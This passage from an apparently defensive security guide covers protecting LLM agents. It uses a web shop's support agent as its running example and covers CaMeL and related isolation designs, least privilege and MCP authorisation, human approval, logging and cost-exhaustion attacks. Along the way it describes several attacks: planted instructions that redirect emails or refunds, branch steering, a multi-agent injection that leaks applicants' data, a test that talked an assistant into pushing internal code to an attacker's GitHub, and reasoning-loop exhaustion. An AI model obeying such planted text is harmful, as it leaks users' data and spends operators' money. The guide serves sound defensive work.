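Blocking the ways an agent can send data out prevents leaks, but injected text can still make the agent take other harmful actions, such as issuing a false refund. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set a stricter rule: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can meet this rule, so they propose six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

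| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never reads the results | Which menu item the model picks, if he writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | The contents of a planned call, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a limited answer, such as yes or no | The answer about his own document |
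| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another model without tools reads outside text | The value that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before any outside text arrives | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The host deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | Which information the model looks up |

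One of their worked examples is a furniture retailer's support chatbot, which resembles the shop agent. They suggest an action selector, with context minimisation if the model has to tidy up the results before the customer sees them. They treat the retailer's own information as fairly safe because only employees write it. The shop agent needs stronger isolation because it also reads couriers' pages and customers' emails. For a tracking page, a model with no tools could read the page and return one of four words: dispatched, delayed, delivered or unknown. A hostile page could then make the agent report the wrong status but could do nothing else.

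### CaMeL

The shop's staff might also want an assistant for less predictable requests. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed separating the planning model from the reading model. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich extended the idea into a system called CaMeL, after noticing that a planted instruction could still change a value that the reading model returned. For example, if the planner decided to email a document to whatever address the reader found in some notes, an attacker who had planted text in the notes could have the document sent to himself.

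Suppose an employee in the returns department asks the assistant to reply to the latest email about order 1182 with the delivery date. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) and Willison describe how CaMeL would handle a request like this.

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

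```
email = get_latest_email(order=1182)
address = ask_reader("Find the reply address", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body=delivery_date(1182))
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one line at a time. It stores the email in a variable that the planning model can't read.
3. The second line passes the email to the reading model. This model has no tools and must answer in the format that the program specifies, here an email address.
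4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it carries the email's tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the arguments and their tags and allows or refuses the call. The shop's policy could refuse to send order details to an address that isn't on the customer's account, or ask the employee to approve it.

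An instruction in the email to issue a refund has no effect on the program, which has no refund step. The most the attacker can do is alter the address, and the policy checks that before anything leaves the shop. In SQL terms, the planner's program is the command, and the email can only supply values for it.

The guarantee depends on trusting whoever makes the request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes this as a gap in CaMeL's threat model, since an attacker may trick an employee into pasting in hostile text. The gap matters more in the shop's public chat, where the person making the request may be the attacker. An attacker's message there goes straight to the planning model, so only limits on what the agent may do for him can contain the attack.

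An attacker can also turn the steps that the planner did write against the user. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The plans contained many branches for possible situations, such as closing a cookie notice if one appeared. An advertisement that imitated a cookie notice could then send the agent to an attacker's website without adding a step to the plan. The researchers call this branch steering, and their attacks got past the checks they added to prevent it.

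Tallam and Miller also note that information can leak without passing through any argument that a policy checks. For example, if a program fetches a page once for every item in a customer's order, the owner of that page can count the items.

### What the separation costs

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which a lead agent delegates work to four specialists. When each agent ran CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so these losses come from the separation alone. They also had to specify the format of every tool's results in advance, because the planner must write code for results it hasn't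 seen.

Other researchers found larger losses on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the researchers' own competing defence completed 59. They had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, and they were comparing it with their own system, so the result may understate CaMeL's performance. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, give CaMeL a completion rate of 67%, also on AgentDojo, but their reference for it leads to an unrelated paper.

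CaMeL did worst on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark designed to be less predictable. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), *AgentDyn* reported zero completed tasks and zero successful attacks for every model it ran with CaMeL. The attack figure means little because the agents completed nothing. *AutoDojo* did not run CaMeL on the benchmark because it would have needed extensive policies written for each set of tasks.

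Screen-based tasks are also hard to plan in advance. Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28% on a single attempt. Their plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for screens that might never appear. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

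Tasks suffer most when the agent has to read something to find out what to do next. For example, a planner that can't read a courier's page can't follow its instructions for rebooking a delivery. Someone also has to write the policies and update them as the shop adds tools. Willison worries that users who face too many approval requests will start to approve everything.

A fixed menu of actions is cheaper and probably safer than a planner for the shop's public chat, where most questions fall into a few types. CaMeL makes more sense for the staff assistant, because the shop can trust its users and their requests are harder to predict.

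### Keeping the separation between agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a lead agent, an agent that queried a database and an agent that sent messages, and ran CaMeL in each. They planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the lead agent both treated the text as data and followed their plans. But the lead agent included a summary of that data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. Because of the planted text, the messaging agent's planner added a step that emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.

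The proposed repair resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends another a fixed instruction and passes any values from tools through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read. The interpreter rejects a request if its instruction contains anything derived from a tool's result. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel.

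Most of that gain came from older models. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, while none of the 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since stronger attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in large tests.

### Tracking where data came from

The tags in CaMeL belong to an older field called information-flow control, which governs where data may travel inside a program. In taint tracking, a common technique, the program marks untrusted data and everything computed from it as tainted. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) groups CaMeL with several recent systems that apply this idea to agents.

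Ordinary agents are hard to track this way because once the shop agent's model has read a stranger's email, anything it writes afterwards may reflect that email. A cautious tracker would therefore have to mark all its later tool calls as tainted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which addresses this by hiding selected tool results from the planning model. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES calls the planner again after each step, so the plan can develop during the run. The paper reports a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues found that a FIDES version of their screen-based agent used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended one, because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

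CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's plans before they run. It converts the planner's program into a map of every path the program could take, and a model checker then searches the whole map for a path that breaks a rule. For example, the shop could require a manager's approval before any refund over £100. If the plan had a path that skipped the approval, the checker would return that path, and the planner could revise the program before spending money on further calls. Rules that depend on actual values, such as a rule that an address must be on the customer's account, can only be checked when the program runs.

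*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further and builds the labels into a small programming language for agents. The paper tests the language only on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with policies somewhat looser than CaMeL's, so it remains a proof of concept.

Tags can also miss influence that doesn't involve copying. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that tracking has to cover text that a model has reworded, decisions that untrusted text has swayed, and notes that an agent keeps between sessions. Suppose the shop agent reads a hostile email in March and writes in its notes that a certain customer always qualifies for refunds. In June it reads the note, which doesn't show that it came from a stranger's email, and grants a refund. Cai and Wen's tool, NeuroTaint, traced such influence better than FIDES on their own 400 test scenarios. It works offline from records of what an agent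 has done, so it can show the shop what led to the refund but can't block it.

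## What should an agent be allowed to do, and with whose permissions?

An agent should have only the user's permissions that the task needs, and ordinary code should check every action against them. Developers can't guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions, but these permissions limit what an attacker can do through it. Some actions, such as refunds, need the organisation's authority, which customers don't have. The developer should put that authority inside a narrow tool that applies the organisation's rules and sends costly or irreversible cases to a person.

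### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy", which David C applied to LLMs, comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in SYSX, so Tymshare let it write to any file in that directory, including the billing records.

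A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write his debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and Tymshare, and could not specify which one to use. Making the compiler check file names would not have solved this, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

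Hardy proposed capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for his output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because he wouldn't have one.

The shop agent can fail in the same way. Suppose the host holds one key to the shop's payment provider, and the key can refund any order. A visitor who did not place order 1182 writes that it arrived broken and asks for a refund to a new card. If the model proposes the refund and the host passes it on, the payment provider receives a valid request from the shop and pays, so the visitor gets the money without stealing the key.

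The agent is harder to protect than the compiler because the author of an email or a courier's web page can also influence it, despite having no authority over the shop's money.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case inside an organisation. An agent that installs security patches has broad permission to write to files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because the system checks only the agent's permissions and not the employee's.

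### Acting for the customer and acting for the shop

Many services use a shared service account, a single login that a program uses on behalf of all its users. Karp, writing on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, points out that such a service needs permission to read anything that any user might ask for. This violates the principle of least privilege even if nobody attacks the service.

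If the agent acts with the customer's rights instead, the host attaches her login session to each tool call. A request for someone else's order then fails, as it would on the shop's website. The order query in which the host fills in the customer's identity already works this way.

This protects the shop from its customers but not a customer from a stranger. If a hostile courier page contains an instruction to send her address somewhere, the agent is already allowed to read that address. EchoLeak worked this way, with Copilot using an employee's own access to leak her employer's documents.

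Users also often have broader permissions than anyone intended. Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, reports in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that LLMs expose old mistakes in file permissions by making internal data easy to search. An assistant should therefore have only some of its user's permissions. For example, an assistant that drafts replies about an order does not need an employee's permission to export the whole customer list.

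Refunds need a different arrangement, because customers have no right to move money out of the shop's account. The shop has to use its own authority, just as the compiler needed Tymshare's authority to record statistics. A small tool can hold that authority and do little else with it:

```
def refund(order_number, session):
    order = find_order(order_number, session.customer_id)
    if order is None or order.too_old:
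        return "not eligible"
    if order.price > 50:
        return ask_staff(order)
    return pay_once(order.id, order.original_card, order.price)
```

The model supplies only the order number. The host supplies the session, and the code takes the price and the card from the database, so nothing in the conversation can change the amount or the destination. The last function blocks a second payment for the same order.

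The developer can also state these rules in the model's instructions, so that the agent doesn't promise refunds it can't give. But the instructions can't enforce them, as the TicketOracle tests showed.

The check also has to run on every call, because an approval stored at start-up may be out of date.

A developer could go further and use Hardy's capabilities. If the customer opens the chat from the page for her teapot order, the host could give the model a refund tool that takes no arguments and works only on that order. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, recommends capabilities for agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026).

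The host, not the model, should hold the capability, because the model handles text, and anyone who sees a piece of text can repeat it. Tool servers can make a related mistake with the identifiers, such as shopping cart numbers, that they often give the model and receive back in later calls. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of an identifier as proof of who is calling. They should also check that it belongs to the logged-in user.

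A customer can still falsely claim that a teapot arrived broken. Shops faced this kind of fraud before they had agents, and the old remedies still apply, such as having a person review a customer's claims once they exceed a yearly limit.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A credential is whatever a program presents to prove its rights, such as a password, key or token. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, using credentials that expire when the job finishes, and issuing credentials for privileged actions only when they are about to be used.

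In one test, Mandiant exploited a server-side request forgery flaw in a tool used by a company's chatbot and recovered the key that the agent used to query service tickets. Such a key is much less useful to a thief if it expires in minutes and can read only one ticket.

Short-lived credentials do little against prompt injection, because the agent misuses them while they are still valid. Limiting what the credentials allow matters more against this attack.

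Short-lived tokens can expire before a long task is finished. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that agents may keep working long after the user has left. The usual solution is a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new short-lived tokens. A refresh token may last a long time, so the host has to store it safely and keep it out of the model's context.

### MCP's authorisation rules

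When a tool belongs to another company, both sides need a standard way to establish who is calling and what they may do. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the standard's current July revision, bases its rules on OAuth. The rules are optional and apply to connections over the web. Servers that communicate directly with a program on the same machine should instead take their credentials from that machine's environment.

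Suppose the shop's staff assistant connects to a courier's MCP server to rebook deliveries. The process is roughly this:

1. The assistant's MCP client, the part of the host that talks to tool servers, sends a request without a token. The courier's server refuses it and tells the client where to find the details of its authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. It may also list the scopes it requires, which are named permissions such as "read deliveries".
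2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the employee's browser, and she approves the request. The request specifies that the token is for the courier's MCP server.
3. The authorisation server issues an access token, and the client attaches it to every request.
4. The courier's server checks that the token is valid and was issued specifically for it. It must reject tokens meant for any other service.
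5. If the assistant later tries something that its scopes don't cover, such as cancelling a delivery, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The client can then ask the employee to approve it.

The courier's server may in turn need another service, such as one that handles customs forms. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing on the token the assistant sent. The server has to get a separate token issued for the customs service.

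If services accepted each other's tokens, an attacker who broke into one could use every token it received to enter the others. The assistant could also take its token straight to the customs service and bypass any limits the courier's server imposes, and the customs service might log the request under the wrong identity. The Model Context Protocol's developers give these reasons against this, and add that a server that starts as a simple relay may later need its own security controls.

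An MCP tool server can become a confused deputy if it relays requests to another company's service and uses one fixed identity there for all its clients. Once a user has approved that identity, the other company's login page may set a cookie and stop asking for approval. An attacker can then register a new client with the tool server and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the login page skips the approval step because of the cookie, and the attacker gets access to the user's account. The tool server can prevent this by asking the user to approve each new client before it contacts the other company.

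The July revision tightened several of these checks. For example, a client can no longer reuse its credentials with a different authorisation server, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. Tabata observes that the changes apply established OAuth practice. The rules help only where they are adopted, and most of the public servers that Padilla tested had not adopted them.

Even a server that follows every rule can verify only that an approved client is calling with certain scopes. An assistant misled by planted text still sends a valid token with its requests. So the courier's server should also check that each delivery belongs to the shop, and the shop's host should check that the request fits the employee's task.

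### Sandboxes and outgoing traffic

A sandbox limits the damage if an agent runs hostile code. Local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers need one because they run with the same privileges as the program that starts them, so a downloaded server might be able to read the private keys in a developer's home directory. The protocol's developers recommend starting such servers with minimal access to files and the network, and letting the user grant access to specific folders when a task needs them.

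A sandbox works only if someone configures it correctly. In 2026, misconfigured test environments let agents reach outside systems. Even a correctly configured sandbox doesn't help when the agent misuses a tool that is supposed to reach outside it, such as one that issues refunds.

The usual control for that traffic is a proxy that all outgoing requests must pass through, with an allow-list of approved domains. A Mandiant test, described in Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, showed a weakness in this approach. The target was an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories and its build and release systems. The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, where many companies store their code. GitHub was an approved domain,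 so the assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and pushed them to the testers' account.

This was a single engagement, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. But the flaw in the allow-list doesn't depend on the model. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so approving the domain approves every account on it, including an attacker's. The Teams service in EchoLeak left a similar gap.

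A simple filter can't fix this by adding account names to its list, because web connections are encrypted and the filter can usually read only the domain, not the rest of the address. The operator could use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but every secret in that traffic would then be exposed to the proxy. In most cases it is simpler to block the agent's direct access to GitHub, which would have made the testers' token useless, and give the agent a tool that pushes code only to the company's own repositories, using a credential that the host holds.

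Narrower read permissions would also have helped. If the assistant could open only the repositories that the requester could open, an attacker posing as the requester could not have reached any other code, although he could still have exported what he saw.

The shop agent has the same problem with email. If the shop sends mail through a large provider, approving the provider's domain doesn't limit who receives the messages. The host should let the agent email only the address on the customer's account.

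### Human approval

For some actions, code cannot determine whether a request is genuine, so a person has to decide. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest requiring human approval wherever a mistake would do serious harm, such as when deleting critical records. They also want a system's designers or operators to choose which actions need approval. If the agent chose, an attacker could persuade it that a malicious request was routine.

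Approval becomes weaker as people get used to granting it. Suppose a clerk at the shop reviews 200 refunds a day and one in a thousand is fraudulent. She will see about one fraudulent request in a five-day week, after approving hundreds of good ones, and by then she may be approving requests without reading them. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) reports that OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists over-trust in agents as a separate risk.

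The shop can keep her attentive by asking her to approve fewer refunds. The refund tool above settles small refunds in code and sends her only those over £50. If she still gets 200 a day, the shop should raise the threshold or add more automatic checks, since a hurried approval provides little protection.

If the agent writes the summary that the clerk reads, planted text can give a fraudulent request a convincing explanation. The approval screen should take the order, the amount and the destination from the database and show the agent's account separately, labelled as unverified. The Model Context Protocol's developers similarly require a program that offers one-click installation of a local tool server to display the exact command in full. Many users still couldn't judge a long command, which is a reason to sandbox the server too.

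Some actions don't need advance approval if the shop can undo them. It could hold larger refunds for a day before paying, or move deleted records to an archive. A person can then check the few that look odd.

### Records of who did what

An agent can make the record of who took each action wrong in two ways. If it uses a shared account, every action appears to come from the agent. If it borrows an employee's login, the employee appears to have done things she never asked for.

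The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges. These actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection.

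A useful log entry records the agent, the person it was acting for, anyone who approved the action, the tool and its arguments. It should also identify the outside text the agent had read beforehand. Systems that track untrusted data, such as CaMeL, already need this information. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to the logs and that a person review any request to delete them. Under those rules, the employee in the patching example could not have used the agent to clear the firewall logs.

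Mandiant advises setting log alarms for illogical chains of tool use, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. That chain is normal for the shop agent, which looks up an order and then fetches the courier's page. The shop would do better to set an alarm for one conversation that accesses several customers' records, or for repeated rejections by the refund tool.

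### How much freedom to give an agent

The agencies that issued the May 2026 joint guidance, all from countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, also recommend introducing agents in stages. An organisation should begin with low-risk tasks, extend the agent's access and independence as it gains experience, and reduce both after failures. It should never grant broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

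The guidance is not legally binding, but National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that it could influence what courts expect of a careful organisation. By the article's count, it recommends more than 100 practices, so a small organisation would struggle to know where to start.

Some of the practices also do little about prompt injection. The agencies want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, but an injection leaves the code unmodified. The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate importance, but those agents may all make the same mistake if they use the same model and read the same planted text. For high-stakes actions, they add a human approver.

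Whether the agent meets the "low-risk tasks" rule depends partly on how the shop builds its tools. An agent with a key that can refund any order to any card is high-risk. With the tool above, the agent can return at most £50 per order without a clerk, and only to the card that paid. Its access to customers' addresses is still sensitive, so a strict reading of the guidance would rule it out.

OWASP proposes a principle called "least agency" in its list for agentic applications, which TechRepublic describes as granting agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Much of this is least privilege. For example, a rule that an agent may issue refunds only with a clerk's approval limits the agent's privileges, and ordinary access-control software can enforce it.

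The new term, least agency, helps with questions that a list of permissions tends to miss. Two agents can have identical permissions while one waits for a customer's message and the other starts tasks by itself all night. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, such as permission to read private records and permission to contact outside sites. A developer who applied least privilege to one tool at a time would approve both. Under least agency, the developer would also ask whether one run needs both, and how many steps it should take before it stops.

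The principle only takes effect when someone turns the answers into rules in the host, such as a fixed menu of actions or a limit on steps and spending. The OWASP measures listed in TechRepublic's article include strict input validation, least privilege and human oversight, which are all older than agents, although the article claims that traditional security has become obsolete.

Least agency also means asking whether a task needs an agent at all. The Five Eyes agencies note that organisations can sometimes simplify or eliminate repetitive tasks instead of giving them to an agent. Customers who only want to know where their parcel is could use an ordinary tracking page, which has no model that a stranger could mislead by email.

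## How can outsiders overload an agent service or run up its bill?

Anyone who can send messages to an agent can make its operator pay for work. An attacker can flood the service with traffic, send a few requests that take a lot of work to answer, or prolong a conversation until each reply costs many times as much as the first. An attacker can also steal the operator's key for its model provider and run up charges without using the service. Narrow permissions do little against these attacks, because the agent does only what its operator allows.

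### Outages, bills and quotas

An attacker can harm the shop without trying to get a refund or anybody's address from its agent. He might cause an outage, in which the shop's servers can't keep up and customers wait or get errors. He might instead attempt denial of wallet, which leaves the shop with a bill it can't afford. He could also use up the shop's quota, the amount of work the model provider will accept from one account in a given period. The provider then refuses the shop's calls, so customers can't use the chat even though the shop's own servers are almost idle.

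The cyber security agencies that issued the May guidance on agents call attacks on quotas "denial-of-tokens". According to ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers the US government, their later guidance, *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience* (2026), says attackers often use up a quota by automating prompts or misusing public AI tools, and run up a bill with complex queries or loops in which a model keeps processing its own output. The methods overlap because a long conversation uses both money and quota, and the operator's limits determine which runs out first.

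If the shop ran a model on its own machines, its costs would be mostly fixed and a surge of requests would slow everyone down. If it rents capacity that grows with demand, the same surge adds to the bill. A spending cap limits the bill, but once an attacker reaches the cap, the service refuses honest customers too. The shop should probably set one anyway, since it can survive a day without its chat more easily than a bill it can't pay. It should also give the public chat and the staff assistant separate budgets, so that a stranger who exhausts one doesn't stop the other.

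The shop can also lose its agent if a DDoS attack takes down its model provider, which stops every agent that depends on that provider. The agencies recommend spreading work across several providers and want operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready. The shop's fallback could be a contact form that a clerk reads.

### How the cost of a conversation grows

The host sends the whole context to the model on every call, so the operator pays for a customer's first message again each time the model runs. Suppose the context starts at C tokens and each turn adds *a* tokens. A turn here is one step of the agent loop, so a message that leads to five tool calls, one after another, takes six turns. The first turn sends C tokens, the second sends C + *a*, the third sends C + 2*a*, and so on. Over n turns, the total is:

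```
total input tokens = nC + a × n(n − 1)/2
```

The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns, and the second grows roughly with its square. Suppose the shop's instructions and tool descriptions take up 4,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, a little less than an average web page, which Anthropic's *Pricing* puts at about 2,500 tokens. Ten turns then use 40,000 + 2,000 × 45 = 130,000 input tokens. A hundred turns use 400,000 + 2,000 × 4,950 = 10.3 million, about 79 times as many.

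In November 2026, Anthropic charged $2 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, its mid-range model. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same price for GPT-6.2 Sol. At that price, the ten-turn conversation costs $0.26 for input tokens and the hundred-turn conversation costs $20.60.

Prompt caching lowers these figures considerably, because the provider stores its processing of the earlier context and charges less to reuse it. With Sonnet 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.10, a twentieth of the normal price. On each turn, the host pays the storage price only for the 2,000 new tokens and the reading price for the rest.

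| Input cost of one conversation | 10 turns | 100 turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 without caching | $0.26 | $20.60 | 79 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with five-minute caching | $0.07 | $1.51 | 23 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with five-minute caching, if the cache expires before every turn | $0.33 | $25.75 | 79 |
| Opus 5.5 without caching | $0.52 | $41.20 | 79 |
| Haiku 5.5 without caching | $0.01 | $4.13 | 318 |

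Even with caching, the cost grows faster than the number of turns, because the host still pays something to reread the whole conversation each time. If the customer waits more than five minutes between messages, as a script can do on purpose, the stored copy expires and the host pays to store the entire context again, which costs more than not caching at all. Anthropic sells one-hour storage at $4 per million tokens, which brings the hundred-turn conversation to $1.82. That is about 30 cents more, and it removes most of the advantage of waiting. Caching also requires the host to leave the earlier text unchanged. If the host puts the current time at the top of the instructions, the cached copy no longer matches.

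A cheap model doesn't remove the problem either. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens, but the price rises to $0.50 per million for any request with more than 100,000 input tokens. In this example, the conversation crosses that line on turn 50, which raises the cost per turn from one cent to five.

A conversation can continue only until it fills the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Sonnet 5.5 accepts a million tokens at its standard price, enough for nearly 500 turns. Input for a conversation of that length would cost about $500 without caching and about $27 with it.

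The formula leaves out the model's output. Sonnet 5.5's output costs $10 per million tokens, five times as much as its input. A hundred 300-token replies add $0.30, which hardly matters next to $20.60 but is a noticeable share of a cached conversation's cost. Some tools also have their own charges. Anthropic's web search costs one cent per search, and the results stay in the context as input for later turns.

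### Floods and expensive requests

Network floods can take down an agent service, as they can any website, but they don't add to the model bill because the host never passes the traffic to the model. AWS warns that even short interruptions hurt generative AI applications more than most, since they often need long sessions and quick responses. It also warns that attackers may use a flood as cover for another attack, such as data theft or prompt injection, while staff restore the service.

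A flood of real chat messages costs money as well. Each new conversation with the shop agent sends 4,000 tokens before the customer asks for anything, which comes to $0.008 on Sonnet 5.5 without caching. If a script opened 100,000 new chats in a day and typed "hello" in each, the shop would pay $800 in input charges. That is about 70 messages a minute, far too few to overwhelm a modern web server. Caching would reduce the charge to about $40, because every conversation starts with the same instructions.

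An attacker can do as much damage with fewer messages by making each one expensive, for example by pasting a long document into the chat or uploading one as evidence for a complaint. Anthropic estimates that a research paper in PDF form takes about 125,000 tokens, so reading one costs $0.25 on Sonnet 5.5. If the paper stays in the context, the host pays for it again on every later turn. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes a more immediate danger for operators that run their own models, in which one very large input uses so much memory and processing power that the application slows down or crashes.

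Limits on message size don't stop short requests for long answers. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* mentions users who ask the model to write at least a certain number of tokens. A request for a 10,000-word history of the teapot fits on one line, and the answer would cost the shop about $0.13.

A model may also do a great deal of work to produce a short answer. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and providers generally bill that text as output. SC Media, a security news site, reports on a method that the security company Forcepoint calls reasoning-loop exhaustion. The attacker adds a harmless-looking request for extra deliberation to an ordinary question, and the model may use up its entire reasoning allowance. If that allowance were 30,000 tokens, the reply would cost $0.30, as much as 150,000 tokens of uncached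 input.

A filter for malicious text or a length check is unlikely to catch such a message. The shop can't block everything that makes the model reason for a long time, because some honest customers ask hard questions too. It can choose a model or setting that reasons less, which suits a chat about orders and parcels better than it suits a research assistant.

### Long sessions and free accounts

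A long conversation can stay under limits on request rate and message size while its cost climbs. In an example from OWASP's 2026 list of risks for LLM applications, quoted by SC Media, a turn might cost about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100, and many such sessions together reach "hundreds of dollars".

OWASP's figures roughly match the formula. In the shop's example without caching, the first turn costs $0.008 and the hundredth costs $0.40. If the cost in OWASP's example rises steadily from turn to turn, one session costs about $25, so reaching hundreds of dollars would take ten or more sessions. OWASP's passage doesn't name a model or mention caching. With five-minute caching, the shop's hundredth turn would cost about $0.025, so an operator that caches well would lose much less than OWASP's figures suggest.

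The shop's limit has to count tokens or money rather than requests, because the same number of requests can cost very different amounts. The script that typed "hello" 100,000 times cost the shop $800 without caching. Sending the same number of messages as 1,000 conversations of 100 turns each would cost $20,600 without caching, or about $1,500 with it.

Long sessions can also exhaust a quota. Suppose the provider limits the shop to two million input tokens a minute, including cached tokens. By turn 100, each call in the example sends 202,000 tokens, so ten such calls within a minute would use up the allowance. The next customer would get an error, even if she only asked where her parcel was.

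Free access makes all of this easier, because the attacker pays nothing and can open more accounts. If the shop allowed each registered customer 20 turns a day, one account could use 460,000 input tokens, worth $0.92 without caching or about $0.15 with it. Someone who registered 1,000 accounts with a script could cost the shop $920 a day without caching, or about $150 with it, while staying within the limit on every account. Others may run up the bill without wanting to hurt the shop, by using a public chat with a capable model as a free general-purpose assistant for tasks such as homework.

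The limits themselves also need protection. OWASP cites an incident at Sourcegraph, a code-search company, that involved a denial-of-service attack and the manipulation of limits on an API, the interface through which one program uses another. If an ordinary support account can raise a customer's allowance, an attacker who takes over that account can remove the limit instead of working around it.

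Slow attacks may go unnoticed because the people who see the evidence aren't looking for attackers. Jyotika Singh, a researcher at Forcepoint, told SC Media that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at how an agent works. The five countries' agencies suggest sending records of token use to the systems that security teams already monitor. They add that a spike in use may also be a sign that someone is extracting data.

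### Stolen keys

A model provider identifies its customers by an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each call, and bills the key's owner for every call made with it. Someone who steals the shop's key can call the model directly, bypassing the shop's website, firewall and limits on visitors. This is often called LLMjacking.

Developers leak keys in the same ways they leak other secrets, including through the hard-coded values and revealing error messages that researchers found in MCP software. Thieves also steal keys from developers' machines. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes a campaign uncovered by Aikido Security in which malicious plugins for JetBrains programming tools stole keys for OpenAI, DeepSeek and SiliconFlow. The thieves sold access to the victims' accounts on a black market.

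A thief who resells access makes money from every token his customers use, so he has a reason to hide the theft for as long as he can. Someone who just keeps the shop's chat busy all night gains nothing from running up the bill unless he wants to harm the shop or extort money from it.

Thoughtworks cites an estimate by unnamed researchers that one LLMjacking campaign can run up roughly $100,000 a day in charges on a compromised account. This can't be typical of small accounts. At Sonnet 5.5's price, $100,000 buys 10 billion output tokens, or more than 100,000 per second for a whole day. A more expensive model would reach that sum with fewer tokens, but a small company's account would probably hit the provider's limits long before then. Anthropic, for instance, gives new accounts lower limits and raises them in tiers as usage grows. The estimate is more plausible for large companies, which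 have high quotas and may have normal bills big enough to hide the first hours of a theft.

An operator that asks its provider for ten times the capacity it needs, to be safe on busy days, also gives anyone who steals its key ten times as much to use. Forcepoint recommends a hard spending cap on each key, and a cap has little downside here. If each program has its own key, the operator can cancel the stolen one while the others keep working.

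### From sponge examples to unbounded consumption

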